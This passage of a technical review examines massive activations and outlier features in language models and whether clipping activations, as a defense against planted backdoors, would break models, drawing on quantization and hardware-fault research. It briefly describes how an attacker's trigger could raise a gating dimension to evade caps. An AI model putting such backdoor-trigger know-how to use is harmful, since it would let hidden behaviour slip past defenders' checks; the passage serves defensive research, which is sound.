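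| Model | Largest magnitude |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 122 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 167 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1,656 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13,248 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 43,008 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 157,696 |
| Gemma-3-27B (instruction-tuned) | 696,320 |

Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-3-27B have the same number of parameters, but their peak activations differ by a factor of about 4,000. A fixed cap set just above the smaller peak would therefore cut off most of the other model's range.

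Some activations in Gemma 3 are too large for float16, a 16-bit format that many programs use to store activations. The largest number float16 can represent is about 65,500. Owen and colleagues cite a developer's report that exceeding this limit produced infinite values and broke both text generation and fine-tuning. They had to run their own Gemma 3 experiments in a 32-bit format.

Chen, Tian and colleagues count 20 of the 24 models as having massive activations. This number is approximate, because they changed the definition slightly. They compare each peak with the median of that token's own row, whereas Sun, Chen and colleagues use the median of the whole hidden state. Qwen2.5-1.5B has a peak of 7,968 but fails the row-based test because the median of that token's row is also high, at 13.9. It would almost certainly pass if its peak were compared with the median of the whole hidden state,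 where values are much smaller. Gemma-2-2B passes, even though its reported peak is only 59 times its reported median. The other three models that fail are all from the Qwen3.5 family and have much smaller peaks, between 122 and 956. Owen and colleagues found one more model without massive activations, OLMo-2-7B from the Allen Institute for AI.

Model size doesn't explain the differences. The peak grows with size in Qwen2.5, from 7,968 at 1.5 billion parameters to 22,144 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2 it falls from 2,992 at 2 billion to 1,656 at 9 billion and then jumps to 157,696 at 27 billion.

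Architecture may matter more. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, so each layer has many small feed-forward blocks and uses only a few for each token. Its peak is 23 times lower than that of Qwen3-32B, a conventional model of similar size. But two other mixture-of-experts models, Mixtral and gpt-oss-20b, have peaks of 7,100 and 43,008, so this design doesn't guarantee small values.

The evidence on training length is also mixed. In four successive versions of Ling-mini, from the Chinese company Ant Group, the largest value rose from 7,648 after 5 trillion training tokens to 10,240 after 20 trillion. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained their own 7-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, the largest value fell from 3,818 to 1,848. Chen, Tian and colleagues say they don't claim to know what causes the differences they measured.

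Attackers usually plant backdoors through fine-tuning, so defenders need to know how harmless fine-tuning affects massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues found that the chat versions of LLaMA2 and Mistral mostly had massive activations of the same size and in the same places as the originals, but that fine-tuning Mixtral removed them from line breaks. Chen, Tian and colleagues found that instruction tuning mainly reduced the peaks in late layers of Qwen2.5. A defender who has the original model and notices a change like this can't conclude that someone has added a backdoor.

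### Sample size and importance

The largest activation found in a model depends on how much text is scanned. Chen, Tian and colleagues repeated their scan on random subsets of 1,000 samples for four models, and the standard deviation of the peaks was at most about 10% of their mean. But each subset contained nearly four million tokens. A defender with only a few dozen clean texts may miss the rarer natural outliers, particularly in models where they occur at content words or only at certain numerals.

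Small image classifiers may also have such outliers. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports unusually large activations in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the kind of network and dataset on which researchers developed clipping defenses. These activations emerged late in training, after the network had learned to classify well. If the networks in the clipping experiments had trained for longer, their clean activations might have been larger. Nobody appears to have tested clipping on a network with such large activations.

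The size of an activation also doesn't show how much the model's performance depends on it. Owen and colleagues removed the massive activations from a range of models, which ruined some and barely affected others. They looked for a feature of the measurements that would have predicted the outcome, but found no clear indicator. Models whose peaks rise quickly, stay flat and fall quickly, like LLaMA2-7B, tended to be damaged most, while Falcon-2-11B, whose peak climbs in several steps, was almost unaffected. But Gemma-7B was also severely damaged, although its peak jumps in the last layer instead. A defender therefore has to change the values in a particular model and measure the effect to find out whether it can tolerate clipping.

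## How attention uses the large values and what breaks without them

A massive activation appears at only one or two tokens, but in some models removing it ruins the predictions at every later token. Capping it changes one token's activation vector, and attention, the only part of a transformer that passes information between tokens, carries that change to the rest of the text.

### How a moderate value produces a spike

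The early feed-forward block that produces massive activations receives inputs of fairly ordinary size. Mao and colleagues gave LLaMA-3.2-1B sequences of five random tokens and compared the normalized rows going into that block. In one sequence, the first token had a value of 8.8 in dimension 894, and no other value in its row exceeded 2 in magnitude. The block produced massive activations for this token but not for the other four, whose values in dimension 894 were between about −0.8 and 1.0.

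To test whether dimension 894 was responsible, the team replaced the row with random numbers and swapped the largest one into that dimension. The block again produced massive activations, but it did not when they swapped the largest number into dimension 0 or 1742 instead. They call dimension 894 the model's massive activation gating channel. All six models they examined, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, have one such dimension, though in three of them the value has to be very negative instead of very positive.

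The block's weights explain the effect. Each neuron's output is a product of two factors. If a row has a large positive value *x* in the gating dimension *i*, both factors grow in proportion to *x*, and the block's output approaches

$$\mathbf{y}\approx x^2\sum_{j}\alpha_j\,\boldsymbol{\omega}_j,\qquad \alpha_j=\begin{cases}W_{\text{gate}}^{(j,i)}\,W_{\text{up}}^{(j,i)}\,\lVert W_{\text{down}}^{(:,j)}\rVert & \text{if } W_{\text{gate}}^{(j,i)}>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

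Here **ω**_j is neuron *j*'s column of W_down, rescaled to length 1, and α_j is the strength of that neuron's contribution. The strength is zero for neurons with a negative gate weight because SiLU shuts them off. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, one of the 8,192 neurons accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared strengths, and the largest entries of its column are in the dimensions where massive activations appear. In the other five models, two or three neurons with very similar columns share this role.

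This corrects part of the explanation in the previous section. Sun, Canziani and colleagues assumed that SiLU leaves its inputs almost unchanged at tokens with massive activations. Mao and colleagues found this approximately true in only one of their six models, LLaMA2-7B. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the inputs and outputs of SiLU had a cosine similarity of 0.23, where 1 means the same direction. Without this assumption, the newer derivation still gives an output that grows quadratically and has a nearly fixed direction, so the explanation for the constant signs and ratios of massive activations doesn't depend on it.

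The first token of a text reliably reaches this state because it can attend only to itself, so the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text. According to Sun, Canziani and colleagues, this map turns almost any token's row toward the direction that the feed-forward block amplifies. Periods and line breaks reach the state in a similar way. Their normalized rows are unusually large in the early layers, which makes them attend mostly to themselves in several heads.

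The small initial value is a problem for a clipping defense. An attacker who trained the model to raise dimension 894 from 1 to 9 at a trigger token would probably give that token massive activations of the normal size. To prevent this, a defender would have to cap the block's inputs below 9, which would also shrink the natural massive activations at the first token.

### What normalization does to the row

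Attention heads never receive a value like 2,622 directly, because each attention block first normalizes each token's row of values. In LLaMA2-7B, a row has 4,096 values. If one row held the model's two largest values, 2,622 and 1,547, and every other value in it were 0.2, its root mean square would be about 47.6. That would fall to about 0.30 if a defender clipped the two large values at 10, and to 0.20 if they set them to zero. The table shows the row after RMSNorm in each case, assuming every learned gain is 1.

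| Value before normalization | Unchanged | Large values clipped at 10 | Large values set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,622 | 55.1 | 33.6 | 0 |
| 1,547 | 32.5 | 33.6 | 0 |
| 0.2 (each of 4,094) | 0.004 | 0.67 | 1.0 |

In the unchanged row, normalization brings the larger of the two large values close to 64, the maximum for any number in a normalized row of this length, and leaves almost nothing of what the other 4,094 dimensions contained about the token. Since the ratio between the large values is the same at every affected token, normalization turns all of these tokens into nearly the same row. Sun, Canziani and colleagues confirmed this in LLaMA2-7B, where the rows of such tokens differed before the feed-forward block amplified them but had a cosine similarity close to 1 afterward.

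Clipping at 10 makes the ordinary content about 160 times larger. Learned gains wouldn't change that factor, since they multiply the clipped and unclipped rows equally. Clipping also makes the two large values equal, when one had been 1.69 times the other. Together, these changes rotate the row by about 44 degrees. The clipped row still points partly in its old direction, but unlike the unclipped row, it contains substantial information about the particular token.

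Clipping could cause a second problem near the end of the network, where a late block normally cancels the massive activations. If that block still added about −2,600 to a dimension that a cap had already reduced to 10, it would create a new outlier. But clipping would also change the block's input, so the block might no longer add that value. Nobody appears to have tested which happens.

### Why attention goes to these tokens

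A head computes a token's key by multiplying the normalized row by a learned matrix. When only two numbers in the row are large, the key is essentially a fixed combination of the matrix's weights for those two dimensions, so it is almost the same at every token with massive activations and in every text. Such a token becomes an attention sink only in heads where the queries of ordinary tokens match this key better than they match each other's keys.

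In LLaMA2-7B, attention concentrates on these tokens from layer 3 onward, just after layer 2 produces the massive activations. Sun, Chen and colleagues averaged the attention scores over all heads and found that they were mostly negative between ordinary tokens but slightly positive for tokens with massive activations. Softmax turns such gaps into large differences in attention. For example, if a sink scores 8 points higher than each of 100 other tokens, it receives 97% of the attention. If clipping changed the sink's key so that the gap shrank to 3 points, its share would fall to 17%, and the ordinary tokens' combined share would rise from 3% to 83%.

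Sinks are useful because a head's attention weights have to add up to one. Many heads respond to patterns that most tokens don't contain. At those tokens the head has nothing to contribute, but it still has to put its attention somewhere. Let *p* be the share that goes to the sink. The head's output is then

$$\mathbf{o} = p\,\mathbf{v}_{\text{sink}} + (1-p)\,\bar{\mathbf{v}}$$

where **v**_sink is the value vector of the sink and **v̄** is the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors.

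Researchers have interpreted this arrangement in three ways. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, describe attending to the sink as an approximate "no-op", an operation that does nothing, because the sink's value vector is close to zero. Sun, Chen and colleagues emphasize the first term of the formula. They found that the sinks in LLaMA2-7B add nearly the same vector to the attention output at every later token and across prompts, so the vector works like a constant. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) emphasizes the factor 1 − *p*, which scales the other tokens' contribution up or down depending on the context.

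The formula fits all three interpretations, and different heads may work in different ways. There is some direct evidence that *p* depends on the context. When Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues compared prompts from a set of 20,000 web texts, the strength of the sinks differed most in the middle and last layers. They also suggest that sinks keep the tokens' rows from becoming too similar, which would happen if tokens exchanged information freely through the whole network. Tokens do this in the early layers, but sinks largely stop the exchange in the middle layers.

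Models trained with a different normalization can have attention sinks without massive activations. But in a trained model that has massive activations, the learned queries fit the keys those activations produce, and clipping changes the keys without changing the queries.

### Removing massive activations or fixing them at their mean

Sun, Chen and colleagues tested how much LLaMA2 depends on its massive activations by overwriting them with other values in the layer where they first appear, then running the remaining layers normally. Overwriting them in one layer is enough because the middle layers neither remove the massive activations nor create new ones. The table shows the model's perplexity on Wikipedia articles, web pages and books, and its average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

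| Model | Massive activations | WikiText | C4 (web) | PG-19 (books) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-7B | Unchanged | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| | Set to zero | infinite | infinite | infinite | 36.75% |
| | Set to their mean | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Unchanged | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| | Set to zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| | Set to their mean | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

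Setting at most four activations to zero gave LLaMA2-7B infinite perplexity, but a single correct token whose probability rounds to zero is enough to cause that. Accuracy is a better measure of the damage. Random guessing would average about 40% across the five tests, since three offer two answers and the other two usually offer four, and both models scored slightly below that. Zeroing the same number of activations of about median size didn't reduce performance.

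Setting the massive activations to their mean over 100 texts made almost no difference to the models' performance. This amounts to clipping them with the upper and lower bounds at the same value. The models therefore depend on the level of these activations but not on the small variations around it. A defender could fix the natural massive activations at their means to erase any information that an attacker had hidden in those variations. The defender would first have to work out which tokens normally have massive activations, and would need a different method for spikes at other tokens or in other dimensions.

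The same test gave a similar result in CLIP's vision transformer, an image model trained on captioned images. Setting its two largest activations to zero significantly reduced accuracy, while fixing them at their means caused a negligible loss.

Oh and colleagues intervened one step earlier, on the neurons that produce the massive activations. They gave each model only its beginning-of-sequence token and identified the five neurons with the largest outputs in the early feed-forward block. They then zeroed those neurons' weights in W_gate and W_up, so the neurons output zero at every token. These weights, which they call "massive weights", make up only about 0.0005% of the parameters in Llama-3-8B. In a second experiment, they kept those five neurons and zeroed all the others in the block. The table shows the resulting perplexity on WikiText.

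| Model | Unchanged | Five neurons silenced | All but those five silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.75 | 104.57 | 10.15 |
| Llama-3-70B | 2.68 | 11,135.81 | 3.47 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 1.41 | 1,785.56 | 2.47 |

With the five neurons silenced, all three models scored between 38% and 40% on the same five tests, again no better than guessing. The chat version of Llama-3-8B just repeated the user's prompt. Silencing the thousands of other neurons instead did much less damage. Llama-3-8B still scored 71.0%, down from 73.0%, so producing massive activations seems to be most of what this block does in that model. Llama-3-70B's score fell further, from 80.1% to 59.4%.

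These results apply most directly to defenses that cap neurons. Silencing a neuron is the extreme case of a low cap, and silencing five particular neurons destroys a Llama model. A defense like UNIT, which checks each cut against the model's accuracy, should leave those neurons almost untouched, but one that set every neuron's bound by the same rule could easily clip them.

Other models are more robust. Oh and colleagues had to silence 50 neurons in Mixtral to cause a considerable decline, and even then the model didn't break down completely. In Microsoft's Phi-3 family, the damage depended on the size of the model. Oh and colleagues suggest that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off outputs so that the model doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them, may have contributed. Owen and colleagues also found that some models perform almost as well without their massive activations,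 so the LLaMA2 results don't hold for language models in general.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested whether massive activations cause attention sinks. In LLaMA3 8B, they removed only what the first layer's feed-forward block adds to the beginning-of-sequence token. Normally, at least 85% of the heads in the affected layers give that token 30% or more of their attention on average, but after the removal, none did. The token's row is normally at least a hundred times longer than other rows, but after the removal it was at most twice as long.

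The removal also changed the shape of the hidden state. One very long row makes the table nearly one-dimensional, an effect the team calls compression. They prove that a single direction accounts for at least *M*/(*M* + *R*) of the total squared length, where *M* is the squared length of the long row and *R* is the sum of the squared lengths of the others. With 100 ordinary rows like those in the example above, this minimum is 99.8%, and clipping at 10 lowers it to 2%. The team measures compression as an entropy, which approaches zero when one direction dominates. In the middle layers of LLaMA3 8B, the entropy normally falls to 0.02 bits, but after the removal it stayed between 0.4 and 0.5 bits.

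Oh and colleagues, however, trace the massive activations in Llama-3-8B to the second layer, not the first. If both teams are right, removing the first layer's contribution worked indirectly, by changing the row so that the next feed-forward block no longer amplified it. The experiment would still show that sinks disappear along with massive activations, but it would have changed more than the massive activations. Some other models, including Qwen2 7B, develop their massive activations in several stages, and the compression disappeared completely only when the team removed all of them.

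### Removing outlier features

Outlier features are smaller than massive activations but affect many more tokens. Dettmers and colleagues set them to zero in models with up to 13 billion parameters. The change affected at most seven dimensions, about 0.1% of the total, but raised perplexity by 600% to 1,000%. An increase of that size would raise the perplexity of their 6.7-billion-parameter model from 13.3 to between about 93 and 146. Removing the same number of random dimensions raised perplexity by about 0.1%.

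The average share of attention going to the token with the highest attention weight also fell, from about 40% to about 20%. This would be a large drop in *p* in the formula above if that token was usually a sink, but the experiment didn't distinguish sinks from other tokens.

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, had already found something similar in BERT and related models. These models end each layer with LayerNorm, a predecessor of RMSNorm that multiplies each dimension by a learned scale and then adds a learned bias. The team looked for dimensions whose scale and bias were both unusually large in many layers, and set both to zero throughout the model, which removes those dimensions from each layer's output. They measured the damage as the average loss on hidden words, which is the logarithm of a perplexity.

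Removing two outlier dimensions raised the loss from 2.30 to 4.53 in BERT-base and from 1.99 to 7.85 in RoBERTa, a later version of BERT with more training. RoBERTa's increase is equivalent to a rise in perplexity from about 7 to about 2,600. Removing two random dimensions had almost no effect on either model. *Outliers Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers Are Driven by Frequency* (2022) replicated these results and linked the outlier dimensions to how often a token occurs in the training data and to attention on special tokens.

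Removing both outlier dimensions from a BERT-base model already trained on SST-2, the movie-review dataset that *BadActs* also used, lowered its accuracy from 92.5% to 71.7%. But when Kovaleva and colleagues removed the dimensions before training the model on the task, its accuracy was 90.8%. The other tasks showed the same pattern. A model can evidently learn to do without its outlier features, so a defender who clips a model and then trains it further might recover much of the lost performance. That would take more data and computation than setting a cap, and restoring a large text generator's performance is harder than training BERT to classify reviews.

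These experiments don't completely isolate outlier features, because removing a whole dimension also removes any massive activation in it. Sun, Chen and colleagues point out that other researchers badly damaged LLaMA2-13B by zeroing an unusually large normalization weight in dimension 2100. This dimension has massive activations but isn't an outlier feature by the criterion of Dettmers and colleagues. So massive activations could cause some of the damage that researchers attribute to outlier features.

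Removing outlier dimensions can also damage a model that has no attention. Mamba is a recurrent language model, which has no attention and instead updates a running summary as it reads each token. *Mamba-PTQ* (2024) reports that removing outlier dimensions throughout Mamba-2.8B lowered its accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, from 69.2% to 7.5%, and its average accuracy over six tests from 68.5% to 51.0%. In a smaller Mamba model, removing them from the input of one kind of layer lowered LAMBADA accuracy from 44% to zero, while removing them from the input of another kind left it unchanged. A defense could therefore preserve attention sinks and still damage the model.

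Outlier features are easier to protect from clipping than massive activations, but only if each dimension has its own bound instead of sharing one across the whole hidden state. Outlier features are large at many tokens, so even a small calibration set will contain many examples of them, and the bounds for those dimensions will be high.

### Between removal and no change

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that clips a trained language model's massive activations at several bounds and measures perplexity at each. Existing experiments either set the activations to zero, which can destroy the model, or replace them with the mean, which does no harm. Clipping falls between the two. In the worked example, zeroing leaves nothing in the two large dimensions after normalization, while clipping at 10 leaves 33.6 in each. The clipped row might still function as an attention sink, so we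 can't infer the effect of a cap of 10 from the results for zeroing.

Mao and colleagues ran the closest thing to a graded experiment, but they varied the gating value instead of the massive activations themselves. Using ten sentences, they set dimension 894 of the first token to a range of fixed values and measured the share of attention that the token received in the next layer. The share was 89% at the natural value of 8.8 and stayed at about that level for every value down to −2.5, then dropped steeply to about 46% at −7.5 and below. Part of that 46% is unavoidable in short texts, because early tokens have few others to attend to. If every token in a ten-token sentence spread its attention evenly, the first token would still receive 29% on average.

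The steep drop suggests that a sink can withstand a good deal of interference and then fail suddenly. If clipping has the same effect, a defender who gradually lowered the cap would see almost no damage until it passed a critical point. Setting dimension 894, the gating channel, to zero should remove its contribution to the spike, yet the first token's share of attention didn't change. Either other dimensions can also set off the spike, or a much smaller spike is enough to keep the sink. If the second explanation is right, moderate clipping might be safer than the zeroing results suggest. The experiment measured attention in a single layer but didn't measure perplexity, so it doesn't show how much the model's text would suffer.

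*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) also used graded cutoffs, but applied them to weights. In LLaMA-3.2-3B, the experiment took channels (slices of the weights) more than 6, 4 or 2 standard deviations from the norm and replaced them with an average channel. Perplexity on WikiText rose from 7.83 to as much as 61.94, and replacing outliers in the normalization gains had a particularly strong effect. But in the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, replacing everything beyond 2 standard deviations raised perplexity only to 10.97, while replacing the same number of random channels raised it to 14.04. A value's size alone therefore doesn't show how much the model depends on it.

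The missing experiment would be simple to run. Sun, Chen and colleagues published the code they used to set massive activations to zero or to their means, and the same method would work for any value in between.

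## Quantization and hardware-fault protection

Engineers also limit the range of activations for quantization and for protection against hardware faults. Quantization stores numbers in fewer bits, and a smaller range allows finer steps between the values it can store. Hardware-fault protection caps activations because a fault can turn an ordinary number into an extremely large one. Researchers in both fields have measured how tightly activations can be bounded while the model still works, which backdoor researchers have hardly done for language models.

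### Rounding to 8 bits

The usual 8-bit scheme replaces each number with an integer from −128 to 127. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, write it for a model's weights, and it works the same way for activations:

$$q=\text{clamp}\left(\text{round}\left(\frac{x}{s}\right),\,-128,\,127\right),\qquad \hat{x}=s\,q$$

Here *q* is the stored integer, x̂ is the number the model recovers from it, and *s* is the scale shared by a group of numbers. An engineer sets *s* to *M*/127, where *M* is the largest magnitude in the group, so that *M* fits.

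The scale is also the gap between neighboring numbers that the format can represent. The largest value in the LLaMA2-7B hidden state described earlier is 2,622, so using one scale for the whole hidden state makes the gap about 20.6. Every value below about 10.3 in magnitude would then round to zero, leaving only a hundred or so of the 40,000 values.

Engineers rarely quantize the hidden state. Existing methods run the matrix multiplications on low-bit integers and keep the nonlinear functions in floating point, as Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2025) describe in *ReaLM*. Most of these multiplications take a normalized row as input, where the 2,622 in the earlier example becomes 55.1. With a maximum of 55.1, the gap between adjacent quantized values is 0.43, which is coarse but usable for ordinary tokens, whose normalized values are typically around 1.

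Llama models don't normalize the neuron outputs before multiplying them by W_down, the last matrix of the feed-forward block, so any spikes in the outputs enter that multiplication at full size. Owen and colleagues cite research that found severe local quantization errors in feed-forward blocks of this design, mainly in early and late layers and at a few tokens.

### Clipping error and rounding error

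An engineer can narrow the gap by choosing a bound *c* below the maximum and setting *s* to *c*/127. The clamp then clips everything beyond *c*, as a two-sided clipping defense would. The table shows the effect of different bounds on the LLaMA2-7B hidden state.

| Bound | Gap | Magnitudes that become zero | Values clipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,622.0 | 20.6 | below 10.3 | 0 |
| 156.9 | 1.24 | below 0.62 | 4 |
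| 45.7 | 0.36 | below 0.18 | 9 |
| 10.6 | 0.083 | below 0.042 | 99 |

The median magnitude is 0.2, so keeping half of the values from rounding to zero requires a bound of about 50 or lower, and a bound that low clips every massive activation.

The total squared error is approximately

$$E(c)\approx\sum_{|x_i|>c}\left(|x_i|-c\right)^2+\frac{n_c}{12}\left(\frac{c}{127}\right)^2$$

where n_c is the number of values within the bound. The first term is the clipping error, which grows as the bound falls. The second is the rounding error, which shrinks. It assumes that rounding errors spread evenly across each gap, which is reasonable when the gap is small. When the gap is as large as 20.6, most values round to zero and the error is simply the value itself.

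Minimizing squared error does not give a useful bound for this hidden state. A bound of 10.6 produces a clipping error of about 10 million, nearly all of it from the four massive activations. Without clipping, the rounding error is below 100,000, even though rounding erases almost everything. Squared error measures how far each value moves but not how much the value matters to the model's output, so engineers have to measure how a bound affects that output, as MMAC and UNIT do for image classifiers.

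### How quantization methods treat natural outliers

Most of the best-known remedies, which date from 2022 to 2024, avoid clipping the outliers. LLM.int8() (Dettmers et al., 2022) uses 16-bit multiplication for feature dimensions that contain values of at least 6, and 8-bit multiplication for the remaining values, which make up more than 99.9% of the total.

A simpler measure is to give each token its own scale, which confines the damage to tokens with massive activations. Those tokens still lose nearly all of their small values, but normalization shrinks these values to almost nothing anyway, so losing them should barely affect the model.

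*Outlier Suppression*, a 2022 paper by Wei, Zhang and colleagues, provides the main argument for clipping. It reports that outliers differ greatly in importance. Some very large ones come from just a few tokens, and clipping them sharply did not harm the model. The paper's method, token-wise clipping, uses the differences between tokens' ranges to search for a bound and judges each candidate by the final loss. Together with a change to the normalization gains, it brought 6-bit BERT models up to full-precision performance. This is encouraging for a clipping defense, but BERT doesn't generate text, and the zeroing experiments on LLaMA2 show that a few tokens can also carry outliers that a model needs.

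Rescaling divides a column of activations by some factor and multiplies the matching weights by the same factor, which leaves the product unchanged. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) used it to run large models in 8 bits with negligible loss of accuracy. Rescaling suits outlier features, whose values are often around 10. A massive activation is much harder to rescale, because reducing 2,622 to 10 makes the matching weights 262 times larger and therefore difficult to quantize.

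**Rotation** spreads a large value over all dimensions. For any matrix **Q** that only rotates or reflects vectors,

$$\mathbf{X}\mathbf{W}=(\mathbf{X}\mathbf{Q})(\mathbf{Q}^{\top}\mathbf{W})$$

so the model can use rotated activations with rotated weights and get the same result. Liu and Chen show that a suitable reflection turns a single large value *x* into *d* values of size |*x*|/√*d*. With 4,096 dimensions, 2,622 becomes about 41 in each, and the gap falls from 20.6 to 0.32. QuaRot, a 2024 method, uses rotation to make quantization to very few bits practical.

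Rotation would interfere with a clipping defense. It would spread a trigger-driven spike of 50 in one dimension across all dimensions, leaving less than 0.8 in each, which is too small for a cap on individual values to catch. A defender who downloads a rotated model would have to undo the rotation before clipping.

**Fixed prefix tokens** exploit the tendency of massive activations to occur at certain positions. An engineer puts the same few tokens in front of every text so that the massive activations occur there, processes those tokens once without quantization, and stores their keys and values for reuse. Owen and colleagues describe one such method, Quantization-free Prefix, as effective at isolating these activations. The beginning-of-sequence token has a similar effect in Mistral-7B.

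A clipping defense could use this technique directly. Tokens attend only to earlier tokens, so a trigger in the user's text can't change a prefix that comes before it. The defender could leave the stored prefix unclipped and clip the activations after it much more tightly. This would work only if all of the model's natural massive activations occurred in the prefix, which would be difficult to achieve in models like LLaMA2-70B that have them at many delimiters. The idea seems to be untested as a backdoor defense.

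### Quantization in 2025 and 2026

Some current formats leave little reason to clip activations. Liu and Chen designed their method for models with 8-bit weights and 16-bit activations, where massive activations cause no rounding problem for neighboring values. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) reports that 8-bit integers for both weights and activations remain a widely used baseline, while 8-bit floating-point formats are emerging.

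Floating-point numbers have small gaps near zero and large gaps far from it, so they handle outliers much better. The largest number in the 8-bit version with four exponent bits is 448. A scale of about 5.85 therefore lets it represent 2,622, and an ordinary value of 0.2 is rounded to about 0.21 instead of zero.

Su and colleagues report that attention sinks and the extreme values associated with them make models harder to deploy at low precision. They also report that adding learned gates to attention weakens the sinks and reduces the loss from quantization.

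Good performance in 8 bits doesn't necessarily mean that a model tolerates a cap on its activations, because quantization clips only when the range is fixed in advance. Systems that compute the scale from each new input set the range to fit that input's maximum, so a trigger-driven spike would survive and the smaller values would lose precision.

### Bounds that catch hardware faults

Cosmic radiation, aging and low voltage can flip bits in a computer. Ko and colleagues examine the effect on bfloat16, a common 16-bit format with one sign bit, eight exponent bits and seven fraction bits. Flipping one fraction bit changes a number by at most half its value, but flipping the highest exponent bit of 0.5 turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

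Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, proposed Ranger, which records the largest activations a network produces on its training data and clips anything larger to those maximums. In one test, a fault changed a driving network's steering angle from 156.58 to −46.47 degrees, and Ranger brought it back to 156.91. Across the image classifiers tested, Ranger reduced the share of faults that corrupted the output from 14.92% to 0.44%.

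The bounds have almost no effect on these networks when there are no faults. When Chen, Li and Pattabiraman ran VGG16 without faults on 50,000 unseen cases, activations exceeded the bounds in only five, and clipping to the bound changes such values only a little.

An earlier method, *FT-ClipAct* (Hoang, Hanif and Shafique, 2019), uses tighter bounds. It starts with each layer's maximum activation on clean validation images, then searches for the threshold that best preserves accuracy over a range of fault rates. The best threshold was always below the clean maximum, but setting it too low drastically reduced accuracy under faults. FT-ClipAct sets values above the threshold to zero instead of clipping them. At one fault rate, it raised the accuracy of AlexNet, a small image classifier, from 51.16% to 69.36%, compared with 72.8% without faults.

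In *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021) tested how reliably an out-of-range activation indicates a harmful fault. They took their bounds from 143,000 clean images. When they flipped a bit in the weights and an activation exceeded its bound, the network misclassified the image or produced an invalid number more than 99% of the time. Faults that caused these errors almost always pushed an activation out of bounds.

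The clean maxima in that experiment varied by layer but were at most 45 in ResNet-50, 360 in VGG-16 and 170 in AlexNet. A bound near 45 is far below the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, so engineers have to measure new bounds for language models.

### Fault tests on language models

In *FT2*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test to a clipping defense for text generators, injecting more than 11 million faults into seven language models. Earlier methods, designed for image networks, often replaced values that exceeded a bound with zero. Sun, Zhu and colleagues instead clip them to the bound, citing the large values that occur naturally in language models.

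FT2 doesn't need calibration data. It records the largest and smallest values in selected layers while the model processes the prompt and produces its first token, then scales those limits and applies them to all later tokens. This reduced the share of faults that led to wrong answers by 93% on average. When exponent bits were flipped in LLaMA2-7B on a set of school math problems, the share was 0.19%, compared with 1.25% for the best earlier method.

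FT2's limits can allow for natural outliers because the prompt usually contains the tokens that have them. FT2 caps the outputs of individual matrix multiplications, not the running total in the hidden state. Since the middle blocks of LLaMA2-7B hardly change the massive activations, limits on those blocks' outputs could be far lower than limits on the hidden state.

The same paper includes a rare measurement of how much range limits reduce accuracy when there are no faults. Sun, Zhu and colleagues tested whether bounds learned from one kind of text would work for another. They chose questions that OPT-6.7B, an older model from Meta, answered correctly, then applied bounds learned from tweets, programming problems, chatbot prompts or translations. The share of correct answers fell by 1.09 to 1.81 percentage points. They describe a test on 50 questions, in which one wrong answer would lower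 the share by two points, so the published figures must average over more runs than they mention.

That loss is similar in size to the damage from faults, since without protection a single flipped bit corrupted between 0.92% and 3.03% of answers. But faults are rare, and badly chosen bounds affect every answer. Better calibration also takes substantial computing time, as learning bounds from 20% of a training set took between 4.7 and 217.5 hours on an Nvidia A100, depending on the model and task.

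OPT-6.7B is also an easy model for such a test. Owen and colleagues set its massive activations to zero, and its perplexity on WikiText stayed at 10.99. The same change ruins LLaMA2-7B, so a small drop in performance on OPT-6.7B is little evidence of how much range limits would harm a Llama model.

Xie and colleagues studied how faults interact with natural outliers in OPT-1.3B and LLaMA2-7B. Both models were much more sensitive to errors in the matrices that write to the hidden state just before normalization, because one large error there acts like a new outlier and rescales the rest of the row. Errors in other matrices stayed more local. Where the model rounds a component's output back to 8 bits, the damage leveled off for the highest bits because the 8-bit range capped the error.

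In these less sensitive components, a few large errors or many small ones did little harm, but a moderate number of medium-sized errors caused severe damage. A limit on magnitude would most easily catch the rare large errors, which the model already tolerated.

Natural outliers can also amplify faults in the weights. Liu and Chen flipped random weight bits in OPT-125M, and perplexity rose above 100 in 26 of 500 trials. They traced representative failures to weights that multiply the same feature dimension. Its value reached about 6 while its neighbors mostly stayed within 0.2 of zero, so an error in those weights has about thirty times the effect of the same error elsewhere. Their remedy is rotation, which spreads out the large values without clipping them.

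Other recent methods check for errors without capping every activation. RangeGuard stores a compact label for each number's range in the memory's error-correction bits. If the number is later read as falling in a different range, RangeGuard replaces it with a typical value from the original range. In one small version, all magnitudes of 8 or more share a range whose replacement value is 8. A massive activation of 2,622 that was corrupted into another range would come back as 8, but uncorrupted ones would pass through unchanged. Ko and colleagues don't discuss massive activations, but they report that RangeGuard kept the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B close to normal with up to one flipped bit per million.

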